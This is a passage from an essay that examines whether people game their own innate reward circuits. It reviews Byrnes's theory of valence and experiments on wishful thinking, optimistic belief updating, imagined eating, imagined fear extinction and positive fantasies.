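and learning slows down accordingly. When w is 0.9, p needs about 55 fantasies to fall to 0.33 instead of five. If brains mostly use some such weighted average, as Byrnes suspects, weak correction may be more common than none at all.

A prediction of sweet taste is easy to correct because sugar either reaches the tongue or doesn't. A prediction of valence has no such single check, but temporal-difference learning can still correct it indirectly. A real reward at the end of a sequence can gradually correct the estimates that came before it.

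### Why people do not daydream all day

One reader of Byrnes's series doubted that this would be enough. Vividly imagining a slice of cake brings eating it to mind much more strongly than looking for a cash machine on a map does, even if the cash is for eggs and milk to bake a cake. If valence depended on how strongly a thought evoked the cake, people would fantasise about it and never go to the shop.

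Byrnes replied that something in the cortex must distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, because people can tell by introspection which one they are having. The valence assessor can use that difference as an input. It would learn early in life that plans tend to lead to the imagined outcome and that fantasies mostly don't. In early 2026 he rewrote his account so that it no longer depends on which signal distinguishes the two.

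Fantasies still have some value. An idle thought about cake sometimes leads to a possible plan, a plan sometimes leads to a decision, and a decision often leads to eating cake. Temporal-difference learning would pass some value back along the whole sequence, with the most going to the thoughts closest to eating the cake. In the toy model, if one daydream in ten turned into a plan worth 0.8 and the rest led nowhere, the daydream's value would settle at about 0.08. That is enough for someone to enjoy starting the daydream, but moving on to a plan feels better.

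Another reader asked why people don't jump between pleasant thoughts about different things. Someone thinking idly about cake could switch to imagining lying under a weighted blanket, then to another pleasant thought, and never get anything done. The reader suggested that thoughts which never lead to reward lose their appeal. But this doesn't explain why people don't switch between two equally realistic thoughts.

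Byrnes answered that the thought of the blanket is less attractive than it sounds, because the pleasure comes mostly from getting under the blanket and soon fades. The mind then wanders, partly out of boredom. His account of planning suggests a further reason. Valence rises when an idle thought about cake turns into a plan to get some, but not when it gives way to an idle thought about something else.

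These replies make it plausible that ordinary fantasies would not crowd out planning. But they rely on a signal that Byrnes infers from introspection, and the assessor can correct only for differences that the signal captures. A daydream that closely resembles a realistic plan would therefore keep much of its appeal. People who spend years on plans they never begin may have learned too little from the result, or their plans may have no clear moment of failure.

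### When correction would do harm

Learning from disappointment works well for predictions about cake but would be dangerous for others, such as the alarm about a spider that has run behind the sofa. If the assessor treated each moment without a visible spider as an outcome of 0, the rule in the toy model would reduce its alarm to 0.11 after ten such moments, even though the spider was still there.

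The two cases differ because a missing signal is stronger evidence against a prediction of sugar than against a prediction of a spider. Sugar that never touches the tongue provides no energy, so the absence of a sweet taste is good evidence that the prediction was wrong. A spider can bite someone who isn't looking at it, so not seeing one may only mean that it is hidden. An assessor that learned from every absence would become very accurate at predicting the innate detector's output but less useful for avoiding spiders.

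Byrnes thinks brains deal with the social version of this problem by learning only some of the time. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he proposes that the brainstem contains a rough innate detector for other people, which responds to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. A predictor learns from its signals which thoughts go with the presence of a person. When the detector finds no one, the predictor's learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds to thoughts. On his account, this is how someone can keep feeling compassion for a friend in another country, when the friend's absence would otherwise gradually train the response away.

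He tests the idea against an extreme case in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an essay mainly about how to design the motivations of future AI. A supernatural being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens too far away for him ever to observe. If he pressed it, his spouse would get a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse because he finds the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant, even though no alien has ever triggered his innate detector. What he learned from being among people seems to extend to aliens, and never encountering one has not erased it.

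But with learning switched off, the predictor is not corrected when it responds to an imagined person. Someone who enjoys picturing their friends' admiration can therefore repeat the thought without the predictor learning that the friends were not there. The pleasure could still fade, because other assessors may learn that the thought leads to nothing.

The gap could also protect the less sympathetic ways of seeing others that Byrnes describes. If someone comes to think of a distant sufferer as a statistic, the person predictor no longer responds, and it receives no signal that it should have responded. Meeting the sufferer ought to change that, because a face and a voice would trigger the innate detector, and the predictor would start learning again from whatever the observer was thinking at the time. Byrnes does not present evidence that this happens, and he describes the proposal as an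 oversimplified part of a longer story. But if his account is right, a change in how people see a victim should be harder to maintain face to face, which can be tested.

A reader of the essay argued that it gives innate social instincts too much credit. Very few people before the 18th century had anything like the intuitions of utilitarianism, the view that one should promote everyone's welfare impartially. Some people now feel its conclusions viscerally, and the reader thinks they learned to from culture and abstract reasoning. If so, compassion can change a great deal when no one else is present.

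The two views are compatible if different predictors follow different rules. In Byrnes's proposal, learning pauses only in the predictor that detects people, so reading about an idea such as impartial welfare could still change its valence. However, a comforting argument can change an idea's valence in the same way, so the pause protects a person's compassion less when more of it comes from culture.

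### Too much correction and too little

Byrnes describes the wider problem as a choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting desires, where sculpting is the process by which reward adjusts what a person finds attractive. Too much sculpting fits desires so closely to the reward signal that they also fit its mistakes, while too little can leave a person still wanting things that the signal, or their own later experience, would count against.

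Byrnes's main human example is addictive drugs. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their innate circuits would reward them for taking it, so their negative valence for the drug is an error by the standard of the reward signal. They never take the drug, so the error is never corrected. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes to keep from becoming addicted. Some people go further and take medicines that change what a substance does to them, such as disulfiram for alcohol or naltrexone for opioids.

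In cases like these, a lack of correction protects people. The steering subsystem corrects predictions to match the ground-truth signal, even when that signal conflicts with what is good for the person. Even if the thought assessors made no errors, the brain would be just as vulnerable to anything that produces reward directly.

The ground-truth signal can also become less reliable over time. Beutler and colleagues (2020) report in *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* that the hunger neurons of obese mice respond less to fat. If later forecasts learn from that response, they will learn from a signal that understates how much the animal has eaten. Correction would then fail even though the learning works normally. This failure also tends to make food seem less satisfying than it is, so it does not look like gaming.

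Selective learning therefore has advantages, but it is hard to get right. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates to desires at some point would work, because it would preserve whatever the learner happened to want at the time, so the order of experiences would matter a great deal. Later discoveries could also change the meaning of an old idea. People usually respond to an unfamiliar moral question by thinking about it from several angles and noticing how they feel about each. They could not do this if their reactions were no longer connected to the innate circuits that shaped them.

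A prediction can go uncorrected even when its object is in plain view, as with a fear of harmless spiders. If the idea of a spider makes someone's heart race, and the innate circuit accepts the forecast of arousal, the racing heart seems to confirm the forecast. Scott Alexander calls such a prediction a trapped prior. Byrnes thinks it can persist through thousands of harmless encounters with garden spiders, and that changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. The persistence of this fear is not gaming, because the fear makes the person feel worse. But a comforting prediction could confirm itself in the same way, and the person would have much less reason to seek treatment for it.

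## Are wishful thinking and motivated reasoning cases of this?

Someone who feels sure that a lump is harmless may be deceiving themselves or may just have had harmless lumps before, and it is hard for an observer to tell which. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to be optimistic about their chances and reluctant to be tested. This looks like wishful thinking, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimism could have other causes. To show that a wish affects a belief, an experimenter has to change what people want to be true while keeping their evidence the same.

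### Wishful thinking under threat

In the first of their five experiments, sixty volunteers in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they were reminded which tilt was dangerous. An electric shock followed one in three dangerous tilts within eight seconds, and never followed a safe one. The volunteers' answers didn't affect the shocks, and accurate answers earned more money on average, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

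A volunteer who dreads the shock would like to have seen the safe tilt. If this wish affects the answers, volunteers should be less accurate when the dangerous tilt appears and more accurate when the safe one does. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking as the difference between these two accuracies. The dangerous side changed during the experiment, so a general habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

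The volunteers were right 72.3% of the time about safe tilts and 68.6% about dangerous ones. The gap was about 8 percentage points on the hardest patches and about 2.5 points on the easier ones, where it could have been chance. The volunteers also rated their confidence, and were paid under a rule that made honest ratings the most profitable. These ratings shifted by a similar amount.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. In one, 221 people did the same task and could lose part of a sum they had received at the start. The gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns was about 17 points. The gap was about 4 points among 426 people who combined eight patches in memory, and 8.5 points among 407 people who judged whether most of a hundred dots were red or blue. Across the four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous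 ones.

The 81% of people who correctly said afterwards that their answers could not prevent a loss showed almost as much bias as the rest, so a mistaken belief that they could seems unlikely to explain the bias. It also seems unlikely that fear made people answer more randomly, because they would then have done worse on average under threat than with no threat at all. They did only slightly worse in one online experiment and no worse in another.

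Wishful thinking did not appear when the outcomes were pleasant. In a fifth experiment, 600 people did the striped-patch task with the same expected earnings of £8. Half started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a particular tilt appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a particular tilt appeared. The first group showed a bias of about 14 points towards the answer they wanted. The second group showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction. They may have been hedging, since reporting the disappointing tilt gave them a chance of the accuracy bonus if no gain came.

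This may be why earlier laboratory work, most of which used gains, found so little evidence of wishful thinking. A 2007 meta-analysis found that people predict the outcomes they want but do not rate them as more probable. The evidence for wishful thinking is therefore much better for threats than for gains. This slightly weakens the example of cake, although a hungry person can imagine cake without believing it is real.

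### Do people see it or only say it?

Motivation could bias what people perceive or only what they report. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of this debate, argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through distinct brain systems.

In a 2019 imaging experiment, researchers tried to separate the two. Thirty volunteers in a scanner saw pictures that blended a face with a scene, and judged which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents that it would contain more face or more scene. The volunteers won or lost this money depending on the actual picture, and earned 10 cents for a correct judgment. They leaned towards the answer that would win the bet. When an opponent placed the bet instead, they leaned the other way, so the word "face" had not simply made them think of faces.

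The researchers fitted a model in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two thresholds. The bias seemed to have two parts, because people started closer to the answer they wanted and also accumulated evidence for it faster. Hoping to see a category also made the pattern of activity in visual areas more like the response to that category.

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, dispute this reading. They had twenty people follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which had moved faster. Eye movements closely follow perceived motion, so they provide a measure of perception that doesn't depend on people's answers. When the researchers paid ten cents for correctly choosing one dot and one cent for correctly choosing the other, people's answers shifted towards the ten-cent dot, but their eye movements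 did not.

However, this experiment may not have tested wishful thinking, because people could have perceived the dots accurately and given biased answers to earn more. Someone who thinks the ten-cent dot was faster with probability x can expect 10x cents from choosing it and 1 − x cents from choosing the other, so the ten-cent dot pays better whenever x is above one in eleven. The shock experiment didn't create this incentive, because a correct answer was worth the same whichever tilt had appeared.

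Wolf and colleagues make a stronger case that where people look affects what they see. In another experiment, people shifted their gaze about a third of a second before an ambiguous picture seemed to change from one thing into another. When 24 people had to fix their eyes on a particular spot, the spot influenced what they saw. For example, when a picture blended a face with a house, people who looked between the eyes needed less face in the blend to judge the two equal. A wish could therefore change perception by changing what reaches the eye.

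Here the loophole that Byrnes describes, in which reward trains the behaviour that selects the evidence, operates within a single picture. It could explain the imaging result without any direct effect of reward on vision. It explains the striped-patch result less well, because 150 milliseconds leaves people little time to move their eyes. The bias there must come from something else, such as where people direct their attention or how they choose an answer afterwards.

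### Good news and bad news

Evidence also comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues on how people revise their expectations. People estimated their own chance of a misfortune, such as a burglary, learned how common it was, and then estimated their chance again. They seemed to change their estimates more when the news was good. If this is right, people stay hopeful by learning less from bad news.

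Critics have argued that the pattern is a statistical artefact. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that simulated learners designed to be completely rational also changed their estimates more after good news when given the same test. In the same research, people who considered pleasant events, such as living past 90, learned less from good news, which is the opposite of optimism.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rational learner can look optimistic. Suppose someone knows that their house is easy to break into, so their odds of a burglary are twice the average. They think the average risk is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, so their own odds are 6 to 7, a risk of 46%. If they learn that the average is really 20%, their own risk falls by 13 points to 33%. If they learn that it is 40%, their own risk rises by 11 points to 57%. They respond more to the good news, even though both figures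 were equally far from their estimate of the average and they used both correctly. Someone whose odds were half the average would respond more to the bad news and look slightly pessimistic.

Garrett (2017) defended the finding. One criticism was that researchers had sorted news into good and bad incorrectly, so he and his colleagues asked people for both beliefs that the sorting could depend on. They found the optimistic pattern either way. He also pointed out that different research groups have found it with variations of the task.

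But a later experiment, *Optimism where there is none* (2022), is difficult to answer in this way. It used events that were neither good nor bad and still found lopsided updating, which wishes cannot explain because people had nothing to wish for. Its results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that made no clear sense. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that people commonly update less than Bayes' rule requires.

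People may still favour good news in some settings. But the updating task produces the same pattern even when nobody is wishing for anything, so it is weak evidence of gaming. The experiments with shocks and losses are better tests, because the experimenters controlled what people wanted.

### Rival explanations

Byrnes and Scott Alexander both explain motivated belief through reward. Byrnes argues that reward works through actions and attention, while Alexander argues that it also leaks into perception.

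The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker treat belief more like a purchase. An optimistic belief is pleasant to hold while waiting for the outcome, but it leads to worse decisions, and people hold the belief that offers the best balance. Engelmann and colleagues adapt this idea to their shock experiment. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the dangerous tilt appeared, and b the probability that the person comes to believe. The person's belief minimises the total cost

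σqZb + ½M(p − b)² + λ(p − b)²

The first term is dread. Z is how bad a shock would be, q is the chance that the dangerous tilt leads to one, and σ is how much the person suffers in advance. The second term is the money that an inaccurate belief loses on average when the prize for accuracy is M. The third, which comes from related theories, is the mental cost of bending a belief, and λ is larger when the evidence is clearer. The best belief is then

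b = p − σqZ / (M + 2λ)

In this model, some self-deception is always worthwhile, because a small distortion brings immediate relief and does almost no harm. But the amount should depend heavily on the size of the prize. If σqZ is 1 and λ is 2, raising the prize, M, from 1 to 20 should reduce the distortion from 20 percentage points to about 4.

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception helps people persuade others, because those who believe their own exaggerations show fewer signs of lying. On this view, the benefit of the belief comes from its effect on other people rather than from the comfort it brings.

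Other explanations don't require the belief to be rewarded. The psychologists Dan Simon and Stephen Read argue that people's thoughts settle into a pattern whose parts support each other, and that people give less weight to evidence that doesn't fit. A juror who leans towards a guilty verdict may start to find the eyewitness more reliable, even if they don't care who wins. The philosopher Alfred Mele is mainly concerned with whether self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, and he thinks they usually don't. A desire can affect what people notice and how they interpret it, and people can demand less evidence for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would be bad for them.

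Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, turns a similar thought into a model with two stages. In the first, the brain estimates how probable each hypothesis is by combining prior expectations with new evidence according to Bayes' rule. Many theories of belief stop there. In the second stage, the brain unconsciously chooses what to believe by weighing these probabilities against what it stands to gain or lose, much as Pascal recommended betting on the existence of God. The expected value of accepting a hypothesis A is

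V(A) = Σ V(A, H) P(H | O)

where H runs over the hypotheses that might be true, O is the new observation, and V(A, H) is the value of accepting A if H is true.

In Rigoli's example, someone's evidence makes dramatic climate change only 20% likely. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If the expected value of believing it is a hoax is only 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change. The chief executive of an oil company, who would lose a great deal by wrongly believing in it, may conclude from the same evidence that it is a hoax. If someone offered the first person a payment m for believing whichever hypothesis is true, that would add 0.2m to the expected value of believing in climate change and 0.8m to that of believing it is a hoax. The person should therefore switch to believing it is a hoax once m exceeds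 about 2.7.

The table lists what each explanation implies about the size of the bias. Some entries are inferences, because several of these theories were not written with such experiments in mind.

| Explanation | When evidence is ambiguous | When accuracy earns money | When mistakes have immediate consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward trains search and attention (Byrnes) | Larger | Smaller if looking or thinking longer helps | Smaller, after some experience |
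| Reward leaks into perception (Alexander) | Larger | Little change at first | Could be larger, if pain follows correct perception |
| Pleasure of anticipation (Brunnermeier and Parker) | Larger | Steadily smaller as the prize grows | Smaller, because bad decisions cost more |
| Persuading others (Trivers) | Larger | Little change while an audience matters more | Smaller if others would find out |
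| Coherence (Simon and Read) | Larger | Smaller only if people gather new evidence | Smaller, because outcomes are evidence |
| Desire without intention (Mele) | Larger | Smaller, because errors cost more | Smaller, because errors cost more |
| Unconscious wager (Rigoli) | Larger | Smaller once the prize outweighs other values | Smaller if the consequences are costly enough |

### What the experiments favour

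Bias grew with ambiguity in all four experiments that tested this, but every explanation predicts that, so the effect of paying people for accuracy is more informative. Engelmann and colleagues made the prize between 20 and 200 times larger. When more money was at stake, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the experiment with the largest bias, where the prize was £8, the bias on the dangerous patterns cost people an expected 87 pence, about what they could earn in ten minutes.

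The dot task was different because people could take up to 40 seconds and count the dots. Here the higher prize improved their accuracy slightly. It also reduced the bias among those who said they had sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. The few people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias at any prize level. Payment seems to reduce wishful thinking when it leads people to gather better evidence.

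This is evidence against the idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses from being wrong, at least if they are supposed to do so precisely. The size of the threat also mattered less than the formula predicts. When the possible loss rose from 10 pence to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the bias grew by less than 3 points, which could have been chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the ambiguity of the evidence, and not at all beyond it. Rigoli's model and Mele's account face a similar difficulty if money counts among the losses from an error. Rigoli and Mele could reply that the unconscious process does not take account of a prize that people heard of only a minute earlier.

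Alexander's idea of a leak fits the weak effect of payment, but not what happened after a shock. If pain trains people not to see whatever came before it, their bias should have increased after each shock or loss. Engelmann and colleagues found no such increase in any of the four experiments. The bias also didn't grow consistently with practice. In the shock experiment, it was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, though this may have been chance. In the memory task, it was larger in the second half. A leak could still develop over years, too slowly for an experiment of about an hour to detect.

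Persuasion is harder to judge as an explanation. The volunteers had no one to persuade, but a habit that evolved for persuasion could still operate when a person is alone. Engelmann and colleagues mention other work in which people deceived themselves to be persuasive, and in which paying debaters for accuracy did not make them less convinced by their own side. They also mention a study in which people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the pandemic underestimated the risk to others but not to themselves. This suggests that the bias came more from a wish to look or feel considerate than from a fear of illness.

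Coherence alone cannot easily explain why losses and gains had opposite effects. A preference could be one of the elements that have to fit together, but then the theory would include motivation. An experiment in which people predicted a pattern before they saw it does support the coherence theory. Their later judgments leaned towards their predictions, even in a condition designed to leave them little reason to hope for one pattern over the other. Some apparent wishful thinking is therefore probably a bias towards an earlier guess.

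The results on payment fit Byrnes's account fairly well, because looking for more evidence is an action that reward can encourage. However, his usual examples are searching the internet and avoiding a book, and people have no time for similar actions when a patch vanishes after 150 milliseconds. His account would have to rely on what they do after it vanishes. They might accept "safe" as soon as it comes to mind but hesitate over "dangerous" until another answer occurs to them. In the experiment with faces and scenes, people did answer faster when they gave the answer they wanted. But the same result would occur if they started out leaning toward that answer, even if they never broke off a thought.

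### Umbrellas and politics

Byrnes's contrast between umbrellas and politics gives another way to test his account, since only a mistake about the umbrella quickly harms the person who makes it. He suggests in *Valence & Beliefs* that prediction markets, where people bet on events, could help a little in areas like politics.

The contrast is convincing as an everyday observation, but umbrellas and politics differ in other ways too. Checking a bag for an umbrella takes a few seconds, and checking the effects of a tax policy is much harder. Few people would lose their friends' respect for forgetting an umbrella. Most people also have no strong wish to believe they packed one, since the belief is useful only if it is true. Any of these differences could explain why motivated reasoning is rarer about umbrellas.

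The experiments on payment suggest that ease of checking matters a great deal. A prize for accuracy gives people a personal stake in being right, but it helped only when they could find out more. The same may be true outside the laboratory. Engelmann and colleagues review research in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive hopes for their own team, and the fans could not look up a result in advance. Payment did reduce bias in one study of memory, perhaps because trying harder to remember produces better evidence, as counting dots does.

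None of this refutes Byrnes, because people need feedback to learn from their mistakes, and a prize they may or may not have won provides worse feedback than rain does. The volunteers did not find out after each trial whether they had been right, and those in the shock experiment learned only their average score after every 18 trials.

A better test would use the same patterns and the same threat for everyone, but tell half the volunteers immediately whether each answer was correct. Byrnes's account predicts that the bias of those given feedback would shrink with practice, especially if they could choose to look again. If it shrank only for people who could look again, the ease of checking would matter more than the consequences. If feedback made no difference whether or not people could look again, the umbrella would be a misleading example.

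People at risk of Huntington's disease show why the delay before consequences might matter too. Few beliefs affect a person more, and a test can settle the question. But not knowing brings relief today, while its disadvantages may be years away. For such cases, Byrnes advises making the truth less unpleasant to discover and the habit of looking for it more attractive. For example, a person might take pride in always asking how their plans could fail. This would use reward to correct a bias that, on his account, reward helped produce.

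### What would show that an innate circuit is being gamed?

The shock experiment resembles gaming in one respect. Innate circuits detect pain directly, and a person who mistakes a dangerous tilt for a safe one should expect less pain. If a learned predictor of pain sends this lower forecast to the hypothalamus or brainstem, the innate alarm should weaken, even though the risk of a shock is still one in three.

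But the experimenters did not measure any such alarm. In two of the experiments with money, they asked people how anxious they felt, and the more anxious people showed slightly more bias. This could mean that anxiety drives wishful thinking, but it does not show that wishful thinking relieves anxiety. If it did, people who were very good at deceiving themselves should, if anything, have reported less anxiety. Engelmann and colleagues recommend that future studies include bodily measures of anxiety.

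Gaming also requires that the bias persists because it improves the innate circuits' reading. A person's bias in one half of the trials predicted their bias in the other half, with a correlation of about 0.5, so it seems to be a fairly stable trait. They might have acquired it through years of small reliefs or always had it.

The results with money raise a further doubt. No innate circuit detects the loss of £5, so its unpleasantness must depend on learning. Yet the bias was at least as large as with shocks, although the experiments differed too much for a fair comparison. A learned value may be enough to make people favour one answer, with the innate circuits leaving the guess uncorrected. Similarly, when someone avoids a book because reading it might lose them friends, their learned values steer what they investigate. Their belief may become badly biased, but this alone does not show that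 any innate circuit has received a false reading.

The brain imaging doesn't settle the question either. In the experiment with faces and scenes, one part of the bias correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens and another with activity in visual areas. These regions are mostly on the learned side of Byrnes's division, so their activity is weak evidence of what the hypothalamus or brainstem received.

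To demonstrate gaming, an experiment would need to record an innate response to the threat, such as a change in sweating or heart rate, and show that it falls when people misjudge a dangerous pattern as safe. It would also need to separate the relief from the belief, perhaps with a drug that holds that response steady whatever the person thinks. If relief sustains the bias, the bias should fade over many trials under the drug; otherwise, the change in the innate response would be a by-product of the belief. None of the studies described here has taken this second step, so wishful thinking is a plausible but unconfirmed case of gaming.

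## Can people reward or calm themselves by thought alone?

The experiments on wishful thinking tried to change what people believed. Imagination is easier to study, because a researcher can ask people to picture something and then measure how much they eat or sweat. In several such experiments, imagining an event had some of the effects of experiencing it.

### Imagined eating

Thinking about food usually makes people want it more. *Taming temptation* (2016), a study of food imagery, points out that imagining a cookie often leads to eating a real one. But Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau found that imagining the same bite over and over makes people want the food less.

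In the first experiment of *Thought for food* (2010), volunteers imagined 33 actions in a row. One group imagined putting 30 coins into a machine and eating three M&Ms, another imagined three coins and 30 M&Ms, and a control group imagined only coins. The researchers then offered everyone a bowl of M&Ms. People who had imagined eating 30 ate 47% less than those who had imagined eating three, and 46% less than the control group, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Imagine each bite, and maybe you'll eat less*. The amounts were small, about 2 grams and 4 grams according to Live Science's *To Eat Less, Imagine Every Bite*, a difference of two or three sweets.

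Further experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. National Geographic's *Curb those food cravings by imagining yourself eating lots of food* reports that people who imagined moving 30 M&Ms into a bowl later ate more than people who imagined moving three, so merely thinking about the sweets was not enough to curb eating. Imagining cheese affected how much cheese people ate, but imagining M&Ms did not, so the volunteers were not just feeling full. Morewedge and his colleagues conclude that people had habituated to the food, meaning that repetition had worn down their desire for it.

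The finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* lists it among 21 studies that a large team later repeated, and it was one of the 13 in which the effect appeared again.

People normally habituate to a food by eating it. In this study, volunteers habituated after only imagining that they ate 30 sweets, so some part of the brain must respond to imagined bites partly as it does to real ones. This isn't gaming, because the volunteers imagined eating on instruction and had not learned to do it for a reward.

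The result also gives another reason why hungry people don't daydream about cake all day. Repetition might make the daydream less appealing, even if disappointment never did. Ordinary daydreams may not be repetitive enough for this to matter much, since the researchers had to tell their volunteers to concentrate on the repetitive parts of eating.

### Imagined safety

Imagination can also reduce fear. Someone who receives electric shocks after a particular sound starts to fear the sound. The fear fades if the sound keeps occurring without a shock, a process psychologists call extinction.

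Marianne Reddan, Tor Wager and Daniela Schiller tested whether imagining a sound can weaken a learned fear of it (*Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*, 2018). They trained 68 people to associate a sound with an uncomfortable shock, then divided them into three groups. One group heard the sound again without shocks, another imagined it, and the third imagined birdsong and rain. When everyone later heard the real sound, the first two groups sweated less than the third and showed less of a brain activity pattern associated with threat.

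Other studies have found similar effects. A brain-imaging study, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*, found that imagined extinction involved a region at the front of the brain that ordinary extinction also seems to involve. According to the paper, the imagined version may work less well and may need more repetitions.

People can calm a learned fear by thought without a vivid mental picture. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* compared people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, with people who have it. Fear faded in both groups but returned in both during a later phase designed to revive it, so the exercise had not erased what they had learned about the shocks.

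In Byrnes's terms, a thought assessor has forecast a shock, no shock has arrived, and the forecast has weakened. This resembles the correction that keeps assessors accurate, except that the sound was only imagined. Hearing the real sound without a shock is evidence that it is now safe, but imagining it without a shock is not, because imagining the sound never caused a shock. If an assessor learns equally from both, its forecast of a shock after the real sound will weaken whether or not the danger has passed.

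Calmly imagining a feared thing is useful for people whose fear is out of date, and therapists use the exercise with patients who can't easily face the real thing. It could harm someone whose fear is justified. A climber who calmly imagines a loose rope a hundred times might become less afraid of loose ropes, even though they are as dangerous as ever. It would be gaming if the climber kept doing this because each repetition brought relief. The experiments show that imagining a threat can reduce fear of it, but the volunteers imagined the sound because researchers asked them to.

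### Fantasies of success

Pleasant fantasies can calm people even when calm is unhelpful. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, proposed that when people imagine having what they want, they relax as if they already had it. They measured this partly through systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after each heartbeat, which tends to rise when people prepare for a demanding task.

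In their first experiment, 164 female students spent three minutes writing daydreams about wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then continued for another three minutes, while the others wrote about whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Blood pressure fell by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and barely changed in the second. The type of fantasy accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people.

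Another experiment used thirst, a need that innate circuits detect directly. Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink each ate six dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they liked. Finally, each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a large glass of iced water.

Among the students who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 millimetres when they imagined the A and by 1.6 when they imagined the water. Among the thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 when they imagined the water and did not fall on average when they imagined the A. The difference among the thirsty students could have been chance on its own, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be. Fantasising seems to relax people most when they imagine something they currently need.

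The thirsty students who imagined iced water are close to an example of gaming. Their bodies became calmer, although they were just as short of water as before. But Kappes and Oettingen report how thirsty the students felt before the fantasy and not after it, so the fantasy may have relaxed them without changing any innate reading of thirst. The students also didn't choose the fantasy. To show gaming, researchers would have to find that thirsty people return to such fantasies because of the relief.

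In two further experiments, people rated how energetic they felt. In one, 50 students expected to enter an essay contest with a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning rated themselves as less excited, enthusiastic and active than those who imagined things going badly, with averages of 2.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the other, 40 students completed two sessions a week apart. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic right afterwards than those who simply wrote about the coming week. At the second session, they also reported that the week had gone less well.

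This last result is weak evidence that fantasies reduce achievement. It only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it relied on the students' own reports. One of the seven questions asked how the week compared with what they had imagined, which puts anyone who has just imagined a perfect week at a disadvantage. Kappes and Oettingen cite earlier studies with more concrete outcomes. In one, students who had more positive fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person within five months. But such studies don't establish that the fantasies were the cause.

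If the effect is real, the fantasy seems to have resembled having a prize more than wanting one, because the students who imagined winning $200 were less excited than those who imagined missing out. *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019) describes people who indulge in positive fantasies as feeling accomplished and happy while putting in little effort.

Whether that is a drawback depends on the situation. A student who imagines an A the night before an exam may study less, but this doesn't matter if the exam is over and the student is waiting for the results. Kappes and Oettingen mention that therapists have used imagined success to relieve anxiety in children and in pregnant women at risk of early delivery. They also suggest that a thirsty person who can't get water might benefit from imagining it, because being calmer would let them concentrate on something else.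 When there is work to do, they recommend imagining the obstacles as well. This is closer to rehearsal, since it prepares people for the work.

### Imagined admiration

In all these experiments, someone else decided what people should imagine. Byrnes believes that people choose one rewarding fantasy for themselves all day, mostly without noticing.

*Social drives 2* proposes an innate drive called approval reward, which makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire seems to feel good about us, and unpleasant when they seem to disapprove. Like the circuit for spiders, it depends on a learned prediction, so it can respond to a thought. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. The pleasure comes at the moment of realising, when nothing outside the person's head has changed. The compliment was real, so the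 reward is not false.

But people can also imagine a compliment. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can put on a pair and briefly picture their reaction. Byrnes thinks this produces only a much weaker version of the reward for impressing someone who is present, but it is immediate and takes almost no effort. He would not be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds while awake. He thinks the resulting feeling is sometimes what we call pride.

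The thought need not be explicit. Byrnes noticed that whenever someone important to him praised one of his blog posts, he felt a strong urge to reread it. He eventually decided that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it, but so faintly that he had not noticed before. He thinks the example is telling because rereading his own posts is otherwise a waste of time.

Such a habit could affect how people see themselves. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers, they may come to regard the wish to walk as their own and the wish to read as an annoying urge. Byrnes used to explain this as wishful thinking about one's own character. He now thinks that people tend to imagine how others see them when they reflect on themselves, so the desires that others admire feel better to reflect on.

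If Byrnes is right, pride is the best candidate for gaming among the imagined rewards. A small shift of attention brings a reward, which makes the shift more common, even if nobody actually approves. But whether this is gaming depends on what the drive is meant to track, which is hard to say exactly. If it is meant to track whether other people are pleased at this moment, nearly all pride is gaming, but if it is meant to track whether a person is behaving in ways that would earn approval, pride about the jeans may be accurate.

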